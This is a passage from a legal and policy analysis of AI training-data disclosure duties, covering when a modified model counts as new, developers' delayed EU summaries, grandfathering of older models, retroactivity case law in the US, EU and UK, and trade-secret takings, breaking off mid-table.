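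On a literal reading of the guidelines, the law can treat a change to a model more strictly when another company makes it than when the original developer makes a larger one. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and went on sale in June 2025. Another company that modifies it in 2026 using more than 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider and must provide a summary at release, covering only the data it added. The original developer could use twice as much compute on its own changes, and the result would still count as its June 2025 model, with a summary due in August 2027.

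The one-third rule also produces an odd result when a company doesn't know the original compute. The company must then use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. In the example, a company whose supplier kept the figure secret would become a provider after a third as much training as a company that knew it. Requiring the first developer to pass on its compute figure would fix this too.

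Claude Opus 4.1 may be an example of the update problem. Anthropic released it three days after the cut-off and less than three months after Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic made it by training Opus 4 further, the company could argue that it is still the older model and that its summary isn't due until August 2027. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists Opus 4.1 among the models that need a summary now and don't appear to have one.

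OpenAI hasn't used the argument for its numbered releases. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) both state that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. However, the GPT-5.2 summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a later release could rely on it. The European Commission limits this in its *General FAQ* by asking providers to update a summary every six months if they train the model on more data, or sooner in some cases.

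Outsiders often can't tell which releases belong together. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that there was a public summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers accepted that Sol might not need its own summary if Luna was its base, but they plan to treat such models as separate, partly because both are powerful enough to pose systemic risks.

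Existing definitions of a significant change differ mainly in who decides and what they measure.

| Rule | When a changed model counts as new | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | When an update materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, including through retraining or fine-tuning | No measure of "materially" |
| California SB 53 | When it meets the test in the developer's own framework | The developer chooses the test |
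| EU guidelines, original provider | Further development continues the same model | No amount of training is clearly enough |
| EU guidelines, other companies | When the change is significant, normally above a third of the original compute | Small amounts of training can have large effects |

A compute test also needs to add up successive changes. In the example, four updates of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would each fall below the one-third threshold but together use more compute than the original run.

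A workable definition could treat a model as new as soon as one of three things happens: the developer gives it a new name or version number, training since the last disclosure has used more than a third as much compute as all the training before that disclosure, or the developer's own tests show a material gain in capability. Outsiders can easily check the first test, and the second covers a company that changes a model without renaming it. The third is the easiest to dispute and might discourage testing, so it should use a numerical standard where one exists. This definition would require more filings, but the law can reduce the work by letting developers report only what has changed since the last one.

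### Waiting until enforcement begins

The EU's duty to disclose information about training data began a year before its enforcement, and for most of that year, most large developers published nothing using the required template. They had some excuse at first, because the Commission issued the template only nine days before the duty began.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that, as of December 2025, the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models was described in only about a paragraph each, although all three companies had signed the EU's code of practice. Open Future suggested that the companies were delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish first.

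*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any. Small teams had published theirs, including the Swiss researchers behind the open model Apertus, whose summary received top marks. The workload is therefore unlikely to explain the larger companies' delay.

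In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers before enforcement began. He attributes most of the missing summaries to the grace period for older models. That explains the gaps for models released before August 2025, but not for one of his examples, Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in 2026 and had no grace period.

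More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* had no list of training summaries in early June 2026 but had one by 26 June. The summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are marked as last updated on 29 and 30 July, a few days before the Commission gained the power to fine. GPT-5.2 had been on the EU market since 11 December 2025.

| When researchers looked | Summaries found | Models judged to lack a required summary |
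|---|---|---|
| January 2026 (Blankvoort and colleagues) | 5 | No count |
| 7 August 2026 (AI Accountability Lab) | 39 | 20 |
| Late 2026 (AI Accountability Lab) | 80 | 46 |

The number of summaries doubled after enforcement began, but the share of models without one stayed about the same, at 34% in August and 37% later. Compliance may still have improved, because the Lab's list grows as companies release models and as researchers search more widely. Some of the 80 summaries are for old models, whose summaries aren't due until 2027. The Lab's judgement that a summary is missing is also preliminary. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 models without a summary, and it sometimes publishes one document for a whole family of models.

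The timing is clearer for new models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the model reached the EU market. Disclosure is worse for the backlog of older models. All six Anthropic models on the Lab's missing list came out between August 2025 and February 2026, when nobody could fine the company. The Anthropic summaries the Lab has found are for later models. GPT-5 appears on none of the Lab's lists.

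Enforcement has so far led providers to publish documents that contain little detail. In August, the Lab's typical grades were C for transparency and C to D for usefulness, and it found no provider that named the websites it had crawled. OpenAI's answer for GPT-5.2, for example, lists kinds of sites, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories".

Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first copyright requests to companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks with the Office. A company with a vague summary was probably safer than one with none. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* describes the requests as a preliminary step that can lead to investigations, and says the Office has around 125 staff.

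A drafter can remove developers' reason to wait by starting enforcement on the day the law begins to apply. The regulator must then have its staff, forms and guidance ready by that day, which may delay the whole law. If that is impractical, the law can start fines later but state in advance that their size will depend on how long after release the developer published its disclosures. To be fair to developers, the count should begin a few months after the regulator issues its form.

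Either remedy needs a reliable record of when each document first appeared. OpenAI's summaries show only the date of the last update, so a reader can't tell how late the first version was. Maynard points out that the EU has no central register and that he had to find some summaries by working backwards from other documents. A public register with the date of first publication would cost little and would save regulators and researchers the search.

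### Why old activities outlast their exemptions

The most serious objection to grandfathering is economic. Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that relief for existing activity weakens people's incentive to anticipate good rules. Bearing the risk that customers' tastes or a competitor's prices will change encourages companies to plan ahead, and Kaplow saw little reason to treat the risk of a new law differently.

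The argument is easy to apply to training records. Suppose that in 2022 a developer can keep its crawl logs for €200,000, and that reconstructing them later would cost €1 million. It thinks there is a 50% chance of a disclosure law. If the law would cover existing models, deleting the logs has an expected cost of:

0.5 × €1,000,000 = €500,000

The developer keeps the logs, as it would at any probability above 20%. If it expects an exemption for existing models, deleting the logs costs nothing and saves the €200,000. The legislature then finds the records gone, and developers can argue that a duty to produce them would be unfair.

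Kaplow's argument holds only if the new rule is desirable and at least roughly predictable. A developer in 2022 could have guessed that legislators would ask where its data came from, but not that California would require the date it first used each dataset. Excusing missing records also weakens the incentive to keep them, though less if the excuse covers only records lost before the law passed.

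*Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), by Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz, describes how an exemption in the US Clean Air Act of 1970 gave owners a reason to keep old power plants running. The Act set federal emission standards for new and modified plants but largely left existing plants to the states. Legislators expected the old plants to close as they wore out, but replacing them would require expensive pollution controls. An owner could lose the exemption by modifying a plant in a way that raised its emissions, but not by routine maintenance, so companies and regulators spent decades arguing over which large repairs were routine. A disclosure law with a vague definition of substantial modification could lead to similar arguments.

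The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US chemicals law to which Congress later added the PFAS reporting duty, had a different flaw. It required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical but let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without new tests. To require tests of an old chemical, the EPA had to issue a full regulation, and it generally needed some evidence of risk or heavy exposure first. It often lacked that evidence because nobody had done the tests. Over almost four decades, the agency required testing of only about 200 of these chemicals. In 2016 Congress told it to review existing chemicals by priority and let it require tests by issuing an order instead of a regulation.

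The chemicals law shows the risk of letting an AI regulator ask about exempt models only when it already has evidence of harm. The power-plant case applies less well to AI, because pollution controls can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a training-data summary costs very little compared with what a successful new model earns. A developer is unlikely to keep selling an outdated model just to avoid writing a summary, though it might if the summary would expose it to lawsuits.

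An end date for the exemption is the remedy in both cases. The drawback is that some developers will withdraw an old model rather than document it, and customers who built products on that model will have to switch to another.

### Whether AI exemptions expire on their own

Defenders of exemptions can reply that AI models, unlike power plants, don't last for decades. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that models that reach the top of its capabilities index stay there for a median of about seven weeks. The EU's 24-month allowance is about 15 times as long. Even with a permanent exemption for old models, a new law would soon apply to the most capable model on the market.

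Models stay in service much longer than they stay in the lead, however, as four well-known examples show.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | April 2025, from ChatGPT | 25 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026, from ChatGPT | 21 |

The average is 23 months. OpenAI kept the two models available to software developers after removing them from ChatGPT. Other models have been withdrawn sooner, so this average is only a rough guide.

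If developers release models at a steady rate and each stays in service for L months, the share of available models that is still exempt t months after a cut-off is:

1 − t/L

If developers keep each model on offer for 23 months, 48% of the models on offer are exempt a year after the cut-off, 22% after 18 months and none after two years. If the exemption led developers to keep models for 30 months, 20% would still be exempt after two years.

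On this pattern, a model released on 1 August 2025 would leave the market in July 2027, a month before the European deadline. The exemption therefore lasts about as long as a model's commercial life. It is unclear whether a provider that withdraws a model before the deadline must still publish a summary. If not, the exemption will be permanent for many models, and the public may never learn what data went into them.

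The argument that exemptions expire is convincing for some duties but not for others. Exempting old models does little to weaken a duty to report safety tests of the most capable models, because newer models soon overtake the exempt ones. It weakens a duty to disclose training data more, because copyright holders have an interest in old models too.

### Open-weight models and old models inside new ones

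Some models never leave service because the developer has published their parameters and can't recall the copies. An exemption that lasts until the developer withdraws the model would never end in these cases. The developer could also remove the model from its own website and claim to have withdrawn it while thousands of companies continued to use it.

For these models, the law should set a fixed deadline that applies whether or not the original developer still offers the model. The main drawback is that some developers will have closed or lost their records. Microsoft's experience suggests that a large company can manage this. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker already includes summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small open models that Microsoft released in 2023, even though the summaries are not due until much later.

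Developers can also build new models from old ones. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that further trains another company's exempt model has to describe only the content it added. The original data therefore stay undisclosed until the first company publishes its own summary. When the same developer made both models, the law should require it to describe the data behind both as soon as it releases the new one.

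An old model can also generate training data for a new one. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2, the company generated synthetic data with GPT-5, its o-series models and models of the GPT-4 family. Some of those came out before August 2025, so their own summaries aren't due until 2027. GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data came partly from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the exempt models are another generation removed. The template requires OpenAI to name the models it used but not to describe the data those models were trained on.

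A full account of every earlier generation would be long and often impossible to produce. A more practical rule would require the developer to link to the summary of each model that generated a significant share of the new model's training data. If one of those models has no summary because it is exempt, the developer should have to publish one within a few months of releasing the new model and state any gaps in its records.

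## When a disclosure duty counts as retroactive in law

A legislature rarely faces legal obstacles when it applies a disclosure duty only from a future date. Retroactive laws face more, but courts in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all permit them within limits, and requiring a report about past training is one of the milder forms of retroactivity.

Most disputes about retroactivity concern how to read a statute that doesn't mention past conduct, and one clear sentence in the statute would prevent them. Fewer concern what a legislature may do even when the statute's meaning is plain. In those cases, the outcome depends mostly on whether the law punishes past conduct and how heavy a burden it attaches to that conduct.

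### Starting from a future date

A forward-only rule treats two similar models differently because of their dates, so the developer of the newer one may complain of unequal treatment. American courts usually reject this complaint. In *Sperry & Hutchinson v. Rhodes* (1911), Justice Holmes wrote that the Constitution's equal protection clause "does not forbid statutes and statutory changes to have a beginning". In *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the city had banned food carts from its French Quarter but exempted vendors who had worked there for at least eight years. A newer vendor sued and lost, because the city could rationally remove the carts in stages and spare those who had relied on the trade for longest. A legislature can more easily justify exempting old AI models, since their developers may lack the records needed for disclosure.

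EU law is somewhat stricter, because the legislature must have an objective reason for treating comparable companies differently. In *Arcelor Atlantique* (2008), a steelmaker objected that the EU's carbon-trading scheme covered steel but not chemicals or aluminium. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that the legislature could start with some industries and add others later, because the scheme was new and complex. The AI Act's two-year allowance for existing models fits this reasoning well. A permanent exemption would be harder to defend, since missing records justify giving developers extra time or letting them state what is missing, but hardly justify exempting them from disclosure forever. Even so, a court would probably leave the choice to the legislature.

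In the UK, Parliament can choose whatever starting date it likes.

### The American test for unclear statutes

Federal courts use a two-step test from the US Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf resigned from a Texas factory in 1986 after a colleague repeatedly harassed her. The law at the time gave her no damages. In 1991, while her appeal was pending, Congress passed a civil rights act that allowed victims of such discrimination to claim them.

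A court first looks for an express instruction about which events the statute covers, and follows any it finds. The 1991 Act provided only that it would "take effect upon enactment", and the Court held that a starting date does not even suggest that a statute applies to earlier conduct. The president had vetoed a 1990 bill that expressly covered older cases, partly because it covered them.

If Congress has not said whether the statute applies to past conduct, the court asks whether applying it would take away rights a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or impose new duties concerning completed transactions. If so, the court presumes that Congress did not intend the statute to apply that way. Landgraf lost because she sought newly created damages for harassment that happened before the statute was enacted. A statute is retroactive only if it attaches "new legal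 consequences to events completed before its enactment". Upsetting expectations or applying in a case about earlier conduct is not enough. New court procedures and orders about future conduct usually don't attach such consequences.

A 2026 law might provide only that, from 2027, "developers shall report the training compute of their models". The developer in the earlier example, which finished a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and still offers the model, would argue that this is a new duty about a completed run. The regulator would reply that the duty comes from offering the model in 2027, which the developer could stop doing. The regulator has the better argument, but it would be much weaker if the developer had withdrawn the model in 2025, because only the finished run would then connect the developer to the law. A drafter can avoid the dispute by adding "including models trained before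 this Act".

The Supreme Court explained that requiring Congress to say clearly when a law is retroactive makes it consider the possible unfairness and decide whether the benefits outweigh it. The Court also listed legitimate reasons for making a law retroactive, such as responding to emergencies, correcting mistakes, and stopping people from evading a new law just before it passes. That last reason supports setting a cut-off at the day the legislature publishes its bill.

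### California's presumption

California courts apply a similar presumption to state statutes. AB 2013 is in the Civil Code, and section 3 of that code provides that no part of it is retroactive "unless expressly so declared". In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to apply a new limit on accident damages to injuries that happened before voters approved the limit. *Myers v. Philip Morris* (2002) concerned the repeal of a law that had protected tobacco companies from lawsuits for ten years. The court held that the repeal did not expose the companies to claims about what they did during those years, because the legislature had not clearly provided for that.

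AB 2013's reference to systems "released on or after January 1, 2022" is probably clear enough to cover systems that developers still offered in 2026. It is less clear for a chatbot that its developer released in 2023 and withdrew in 2025. The presumption against retroactivity gives that developer a further argument that it owed no documentation, because it withdrew the product before the deadline.

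SB 53 does not expressly extend its reporting duty to incidents that a developer discovered before the law applied. Under the same presumption, a court would probably hold that the developer did not have to report them.

### Rules made by agencies

A regulator has less freedom than the legislature to make retroactive rules. The Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) concerned a 1981 rule that lowered some hospitals' payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. A lower court struck the rule down because the government had not consulted the public first. In 1984 the government reissued the rule, backdated it to July 1981, and required seven hospitals to return more than $2 million. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the backdating, holding that an agency can make retroactive rules only if Congress expressly gives it that power.

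Justice Scalia agreed with the result and added a distinction that is useful for disclosure laws. A rule is retroactive in the strict sense if it changes what the law was in the past. It has only "secondary" retroactivity if it changes the future consequences of something already done. His example was a rule that taxes the future income of trusts, including those set up when such income was tax-free. The rule makes the old trusts less attractive but does not change the tax for earlier years. A court may still strike down a rule with secondary retroactivity as arbitrary if, for instance, it makes a large investment worthless after the investor relied on the earlier rule.

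Suppose an AI regulator adds a question about synthetic data to its form in 2028. The rule applies to the future if developers must answer the question in their next filing, even for a 2024 model. But if the regulator declares 2026 filings defective because they lacked the answer, it changes the law for 2026.

Scalia also suggested that when an agency misses a deadline for issuing a rule, its statute may implicitly allow a reasonable retroactive rule. A regulator shouldn't depend on that. A legislature that expects its regulator to issue forms late should expressly authorise the regulator to cover models released in the meantime. *Bowen* governs only federal agencies, but express authorisation would also help a state agency such as New York's new AI office.

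### How far back Congress may reach

Even if Congress has made its meaning clear, a company can still argue that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. In the Supreme Court case *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), mine operators challenged a law that made them compensate miners disabled by black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, including miners who had left the industry before the law was passed. The operators objected that they had not expected to be liable for acts that were lawful at the time and whose danger they had not fully known.

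The operators lost. A challenger has to show that the legislature acted in "an arbitrary and irrational way", and a law can pass this test even if it creates a new duty based on past acts. However, the legislature must justify the law's retroactive effect as well as its future effect. The Court said it would hesitate to accept deterrence or blame as a justification, since nobody can deter a completed act and the operators may have relied on the law as it stood. It instead accepted the justification that the cost of the disease should fall on those who had profited from the miners' work.

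A look-back date for AI therefore needs a reason that concerns the present, and the legislature should state that reason in the statute. It could say that people use the model today, or that an artist still has a claim over work copied in 2022. Both are much better reasons than the belief that developers should have kept better records in 2022, which is a poor basis for a look-back date.

The mine operators also complained that new competitors escaped the burden, but the Court left that choice to Congress. A court would probably respond the same way if an older AI company objected to documenting six years of models when a newer rival had only one to describe.

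The Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) shows that the Constitution limits retroactive liability, though not exactly where the limit lies. A 1992 law made Eastern, which had left coal mining in 1965, pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it before it left. Five of the nine justices found this unconstitutional, but for different reasons. Four considered it a taking of Eastern's property without compensation. Justice Kennedy relied on due process instead, because he thought the takings clause did not apply to a law that imposed a general debt without taking any particular property.

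The other four Supreme Court justices would have upheld the law. They agreed with Kennedy that due process was the right test, but thought it fair to charge a company that had profited from these miners and helped lead them to expect lifelong care. Five justices therefore voted against the law and five favored using due process to judge this kind of debt, but only Kennedy did both.

Few disclosure duties impose a burden close to the one in *Eastern*. Reconstructing old crawl logs can be expensive, but it costs far less than paying for the health care of a thousand people, and the duty ends when the developer files the report. How far back a law reaches doesn't decide the matter alone, but AB 2013 looked back less than three years from its passage, compared with almost three decades in *Eastern*. A company that gave up AI in 2021 has the strongest argument that a disclosure duty is unfair,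 because it no longer earns anything from its models and may have dismissed everyone who knew how they were made. A law should excuse such a company or require only the documents it still has.

These cases concern money and the cost of compliance. In *xAI v. Bonta*, its lawsuit against California, xAI has raised the separate question of whether forced disclosure takes a developer's trade secrets.

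### A duty to register because of past conduct

The closest American precedent for a status-based duty comes from criminal justice. A 1994 Alaska law required convicted sex offenders to register with the police, and the state published much of what they reported. Two men who had left prison in 1990 had to update their details every three months. They argued that the law punished them again for old crimes, in violation of the Ex Post Facto Clause, the Constitution's ban on retroactive punishment.

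In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld Alaska's registration law by six votes to three. The Court first asked whether the legislature meant to punish. If it did not, the challenger needs "the clearest proof" that the law's effects are still punitive. Alaska's stated aim was public safety, and the Court did not regard the "dissemination of truthful information in furtherance of a legitimate governmental objective" as punishment. The state could prosecute an offender for failing to register, but that prosecution would be separate from his original offence.

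Under *Smith*, a state may require lifelong reports from people because of old convictions, so requiring a company to report how many FLOP it used in 2023 can hardly count as punishment. The comparison is weaker for a developer's list of datasets, which is usually secret, because most of the information about the Alaskan men was already public. The Court also left open whether a reporting duty might violate other parts of the Constitution.

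A fine for not disclosing before the law took effect, however, has no future purpose, because the developer can't go back and file in 2023. Courts could still strike down the fine if the law called it "civil", since they also look at its effects. In *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court remarked that even retroactive punitive damages, which one private party pays another, would raise "a serious constitutional question".

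### European Union law

EU courts rely on two principles. Legal certainty requires that people can find out what the law demands of them before they act. Legitimate expectations protect someone who relied on a specific assurance from the authorities. The Court of Justice combined the two in *Racke* (1979), a case about charges on imported wine. It held that a measure normally cannot take effect before its publication, but exceptionally may if its purpose requires this and it respects the legitimate expectations of those affected.

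There is no such exception for penalties. In *Kirk* (1984), the British authorities prosecuted a Danish skipper for fishing in British waters in January 1983. An EU regulation adopted later that month authorised the British restriction with effect from 1 January. The Court held that the regulation could not retroactively make his conduct punishable. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now contains the same rule and also forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence.

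EU law distinguishes, much as Scalia did, between changing the past effects of a situation and governing its future effects. In *Tomadini* (1979), an Italian pasta exporter objected to new charges, and the Court replied that companies cannot generally expect to be free from new rules on the future effects of situations that began under old ones. Article 111(3) of the AI Act likewise governs future effects. A provider that released a model in 2023 must have a summary by August 2027, but does not become liable for having had none in 2023.

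An official promise can change the result. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted an EU payment to stop delivering milk for five years. When he wanted to resume deliveries, new rules gave him no quota because he had delivered nothing in the reference year. The Court ruled in his favour because the EU had encouraged the conduct that now excluded him. AI developers have no comparable promise, since the absence of a law requiring training-data summaries in 2022 did not assure them that no law ever would.

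Developers also had some warning, though how much depends on the year. In *Plantanol* (2009), a case about Germany's early withdrawal of a tax exemption for biofuels, the Court said that a prudent business cannot rely on a rule if it could foresee that the rule would change. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but that draft did not require a summary of training data. The European Parliament proposed that requirement in June 2023. A developer that deleted its logs in 2024 therefore has a weaker complaint than one that deleted them in 2022.

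Companies may also be entitled to time to comply. Hungary banned slot machines outside casinos with almost no notice, and in *Berlington Hungary* (2015) the Court held that a legislature that withdraws licences must give operators either enough time to adapt or reasonable compensation. A developer asked to document several old models within a month could use that argument, at least if it would otherwise have to withdraw them. The argument would fail against the AI Act, which allows three years.

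It is harder to say whether the Commission could fine a provider for having no summary between August 2025 and August 2026, before its power to fine began. The provider could argue that no fine applied at the time. The Commission could reply that the Act had announced both the duty and the fine in 2024. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court let the Commission use a harsher method of calculating fines for older price-fixing because companies could have foreseen the change. But in that case the Commission already had the power to fine when the price-fixing took place. The Commission avoids the problem by targeting non-compliance that continues after its power begins.

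### The United Kingdom and the European Convention on Human Rights

British courts treat retroactivity as a question of fairness and degree. The leading case is *L'Office Cherifien des Phosphates v Yamashita-Shinnihon Steamship* (1994). A new statute let arbitrators dismiss a claim if the claimant had inexcusably delayed it. An arbitrator dismissed a claim by a shipping company whose delay included years before the statute came into force. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the dismissal.

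Lord Mustill wrote that the presumption against retroactive statutes rests on "simple fairness, which ought to be the basis of every legal rule". A court should weigh how far the statute reaches back, the value of the rights it affects, how much it reduces that value, and how clear Parliament's words are. It should then ask whether the result is so unfair that Parliament cannot have meant it. In the case before him, any right the claimant had to delay did not deserve protection, and the claimant had been able to pursue its claim after Parliament announced the change.

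Under this test, asking how much compute was used to train an old model is plainly fair, because answering takes a few hours and removes no right. A request for every web domain scraped since 2018, with a large fine for any omission, would need much clearer statutory wording.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU, forbids punishing someone for an act that was not an offence at the time, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one then in force. In *Welch v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach when a court confiscated a drug dealer's assets under a law passed after his offences. The British government called the order preventive, but the European Court looked at its effect. In *Gardel v France* (2009), it held that adding a man to a sex-offender register for a crime committed before the register existed was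 not a penalty, the same conclusion as in *Smith v. Doe*.

The Convention also protects property, and a law that interferes with property rights must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court blocked a Welsh bill that would have made employers and their insurers pay hospital costs for asbestos disease, even where the exposure and the insurance contracts were decades old. The majority required a special justification for rewriting old liabilities and found none. As in *Eastern*, the burden was a large debt, and a duty to file an inexpensive report would face a much easier test.

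Parliament, unlike the Welsh legislature, can override these limits with an Act whose wording is clear enough. A court can then declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but cannot strike it down.

### Applying the tests to the four designs

| Design | United States | European Union | UK and the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-only rule | Valid with any rational reason for the date | Valid with an objective reason for treating old and new models differently | Valid |
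| Catch-up deadline | Valid, if the text covers existing models | Valid as a rule on future effects, if providers have enough time | Valid, if providers have enough time |
| Look-back date | Valid with express words and a reason that concerns the present | Valid for models still on offer, harder to justify for withdrawn ones | Valid with clear words and a proportionate burden |
| Status-based duty | Usually not retroactive if it depends on present activity | Valid as a rule on future effects | Usually fair |
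| Fine for earlier silence | Unconstitutional if punitive | Prohibited | Breach of Article 7 if it is a penalty |

For the status-based row, the answer depends on the drafting. A duty on anyone who "offers" a model concerns the present, but a duty on anyone who "has trained" one can rest on a completed act alone, as in California and New York. A developer that has since left the business could call such a duty retroactive. This hardly matters for incident reports, because the discovery of the incident is new. To require a description of old training data, a drafter should tie the duty to a present activity or expressly cover former developers.

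A legislature might also try to defend a fine for earlier silence by calling the silence a "continuing violation" that began in 2023. Courts would probably still treat the part of the fine that covers the time before the law as retroactive, because the developer could not have ended a violation that did not yet exist.

### Reports that lead to lawsuits

The strongest objection to applying a disclosure duty to past conduct is that a truthful report can cost a developer far more than the work of writing it. Suppose a developer copied a collection of books in 2022, believing that American copyright law allowed it, and told nobody. A 2027 law requires it to name the collection, and the books' authors read the report and sue. If the developer had known in 2022 that it would have to disclose its sources, it might have bought licences or used other books, but it can't make that choice now.

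The sums can be large. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over pirated copies. Suppose a developer would owe $200 million if the authors found out and won. If the chance of that is 5%, its expected cost is $10 million. If the report raises the chance to 50%, the expected cost rises to $100 million, although copyright law hasn't changed.

The usual reply, that the liability comes from copyright or privacy law that already applied in 2022, is right but not quite enough. In *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court refused to attach new damages to harassment that was already unlawful. The developer can say that a tenfold rise in its expected costs has much the same effect as new damages.

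The 1991 Act gave victims a remedy they hadn't had, whereas a disclosure law makes it easier for authors to learn of a claim they may already have. It gives them no new remedy and makes no copying unlawful. The developer loses secrecy about a possible wrong, and none of the three legal systems treats the hope of remaining undetected as a reason for protection. *Smith v. Doe* offers some support, since the Supreme Court attributed the men's difficulties to their convictions and not to the register, but those convictions were already public.

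Time limits on copyright lawsuits protect developers less than they may hope. An American copyright owner has three years to sue, but many courts count from the day the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. In those courts, an owner may still be able to sue in 2030 over a secret use from 2022. A clear public report of the use would start the three years and eventually give the developer some certainty.

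The most sympathetic developer is one whose use was lawful but disputed, because it may win every case and still pay its lawyers for years. A legislature can reduce this risk by providing that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing and by limiting the questions to facts. EU law already has a similar limit. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to hand over facts and documents, even incriminating ones, but may not force it to admit an infringement. On that approach, a regulator could ask a developer which book collections it used, but not which of them it used unlawfully.

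A legislature could go further and bar the use of the report as evidence in court. That makes sense for safety incidents, where the aim is to learn about problems quickly. For training data, it would defeat one of the law's main purposes, since the EU requires summaries partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. The objection justifies careful wording and some protection for developers that report honestly, but not an exemption for old models.

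### The rule-of-law objection

Some critics would object to retroactive disclosure duties even if every court allowed them. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic version of their argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where he called a retroactive law, taken by itself, "truly a monstrosity". He argued that law guides people through rules set in advance, and that nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet.

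Retroactive laws also carry a political danger because, as the Supreme Court warned in *Landgraf*, legislators may use them to take revenge on unpopular groups. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, and they have many opponents, so a look-back date with a high compute threshold might in effect single them out. A legislature can reduce the suspicion that it is targeting them by using the same threshold for old and new models and by choosing a date for a stated reason, such as the age of the oldest models in wide use.

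Fuller's main argument is strong against a fine for earlier silence but much weaker against a duty to file a report next year, which a developer can read about, plan for and obey. He also accepted that retroactive laws are sometimes needed to repair mistakes. In his example, a state requires a special stamp on every marriage certificate, the press that prints the stamps breaks down, and couples marry without knowing that their marriages are void. A later law validating the marriages helps the couples and harms nobody. Fuller also did not think that relying on a law entitled people to expect it to stay the same.

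His defenders can answer that the choices that mattered came earlier. A developer may be free to decide in 2027 whether to file, but it chose its data and deleted its logs in 2022 without any guidance. Kaplow argues that companies should anticipate good rules, but this reply works only where they could have predicted the rule.

Fuller also held that law should not demand the impossible. That principle applies to lost records better than his objection to retroactivity does, and it is a good reason to let developers state what is missing.

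## Trade secrets created before the law

A developer that kept good records may object to disclosing them because they are valuable. If a law makes the developer publish where it found its training data in 2023, competitors will learn those sources, and the developer can't make them secret again.

In the United States, a developer can argue that forcing it to disclose trade secrets takes its property. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the federal and state governments to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The government may therefore owe compensation even if the disclosure law passes every test of retroactivity. Dates also matter to a takings claim, because courts consider what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested.

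### When a trade secret counts as property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. To show that it makes such efforts, xAI tells the court that its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need for their work.

AI companies rely heavily on trade secret protection. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a model's parameters come from a mathematical process without a human author, so copyright probably doesn't cover them, and that better data selection is rarely specific enough to patent. Unlike patent rights, trade secret rights end when the owner publishes the information.

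Some government actions are takings automatically, such as seizing property or removing all its economic value. Courts judge most others by three factors from *Penn Central v. City of New York* (1978), in which the owners of Grand Central Terminal lost their claim after the city refused to let them build an office tower above the station:

- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with the owner's investment-backed expectations, meaning what it could reasonably rely on when it spent the money;
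- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a seizure or a general rule for the public's benefit.

A look-back date bears mainly on the second factor.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, decided in 1984. Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the EPA before selling them, and it had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. Monsanto sued after Congress amended the pesticide law in 1978 so that the EPA could publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products.

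The Court agreed that a trade secret recognised by state law is property under the Takings Clause. Whether the EPA would be taking that property depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
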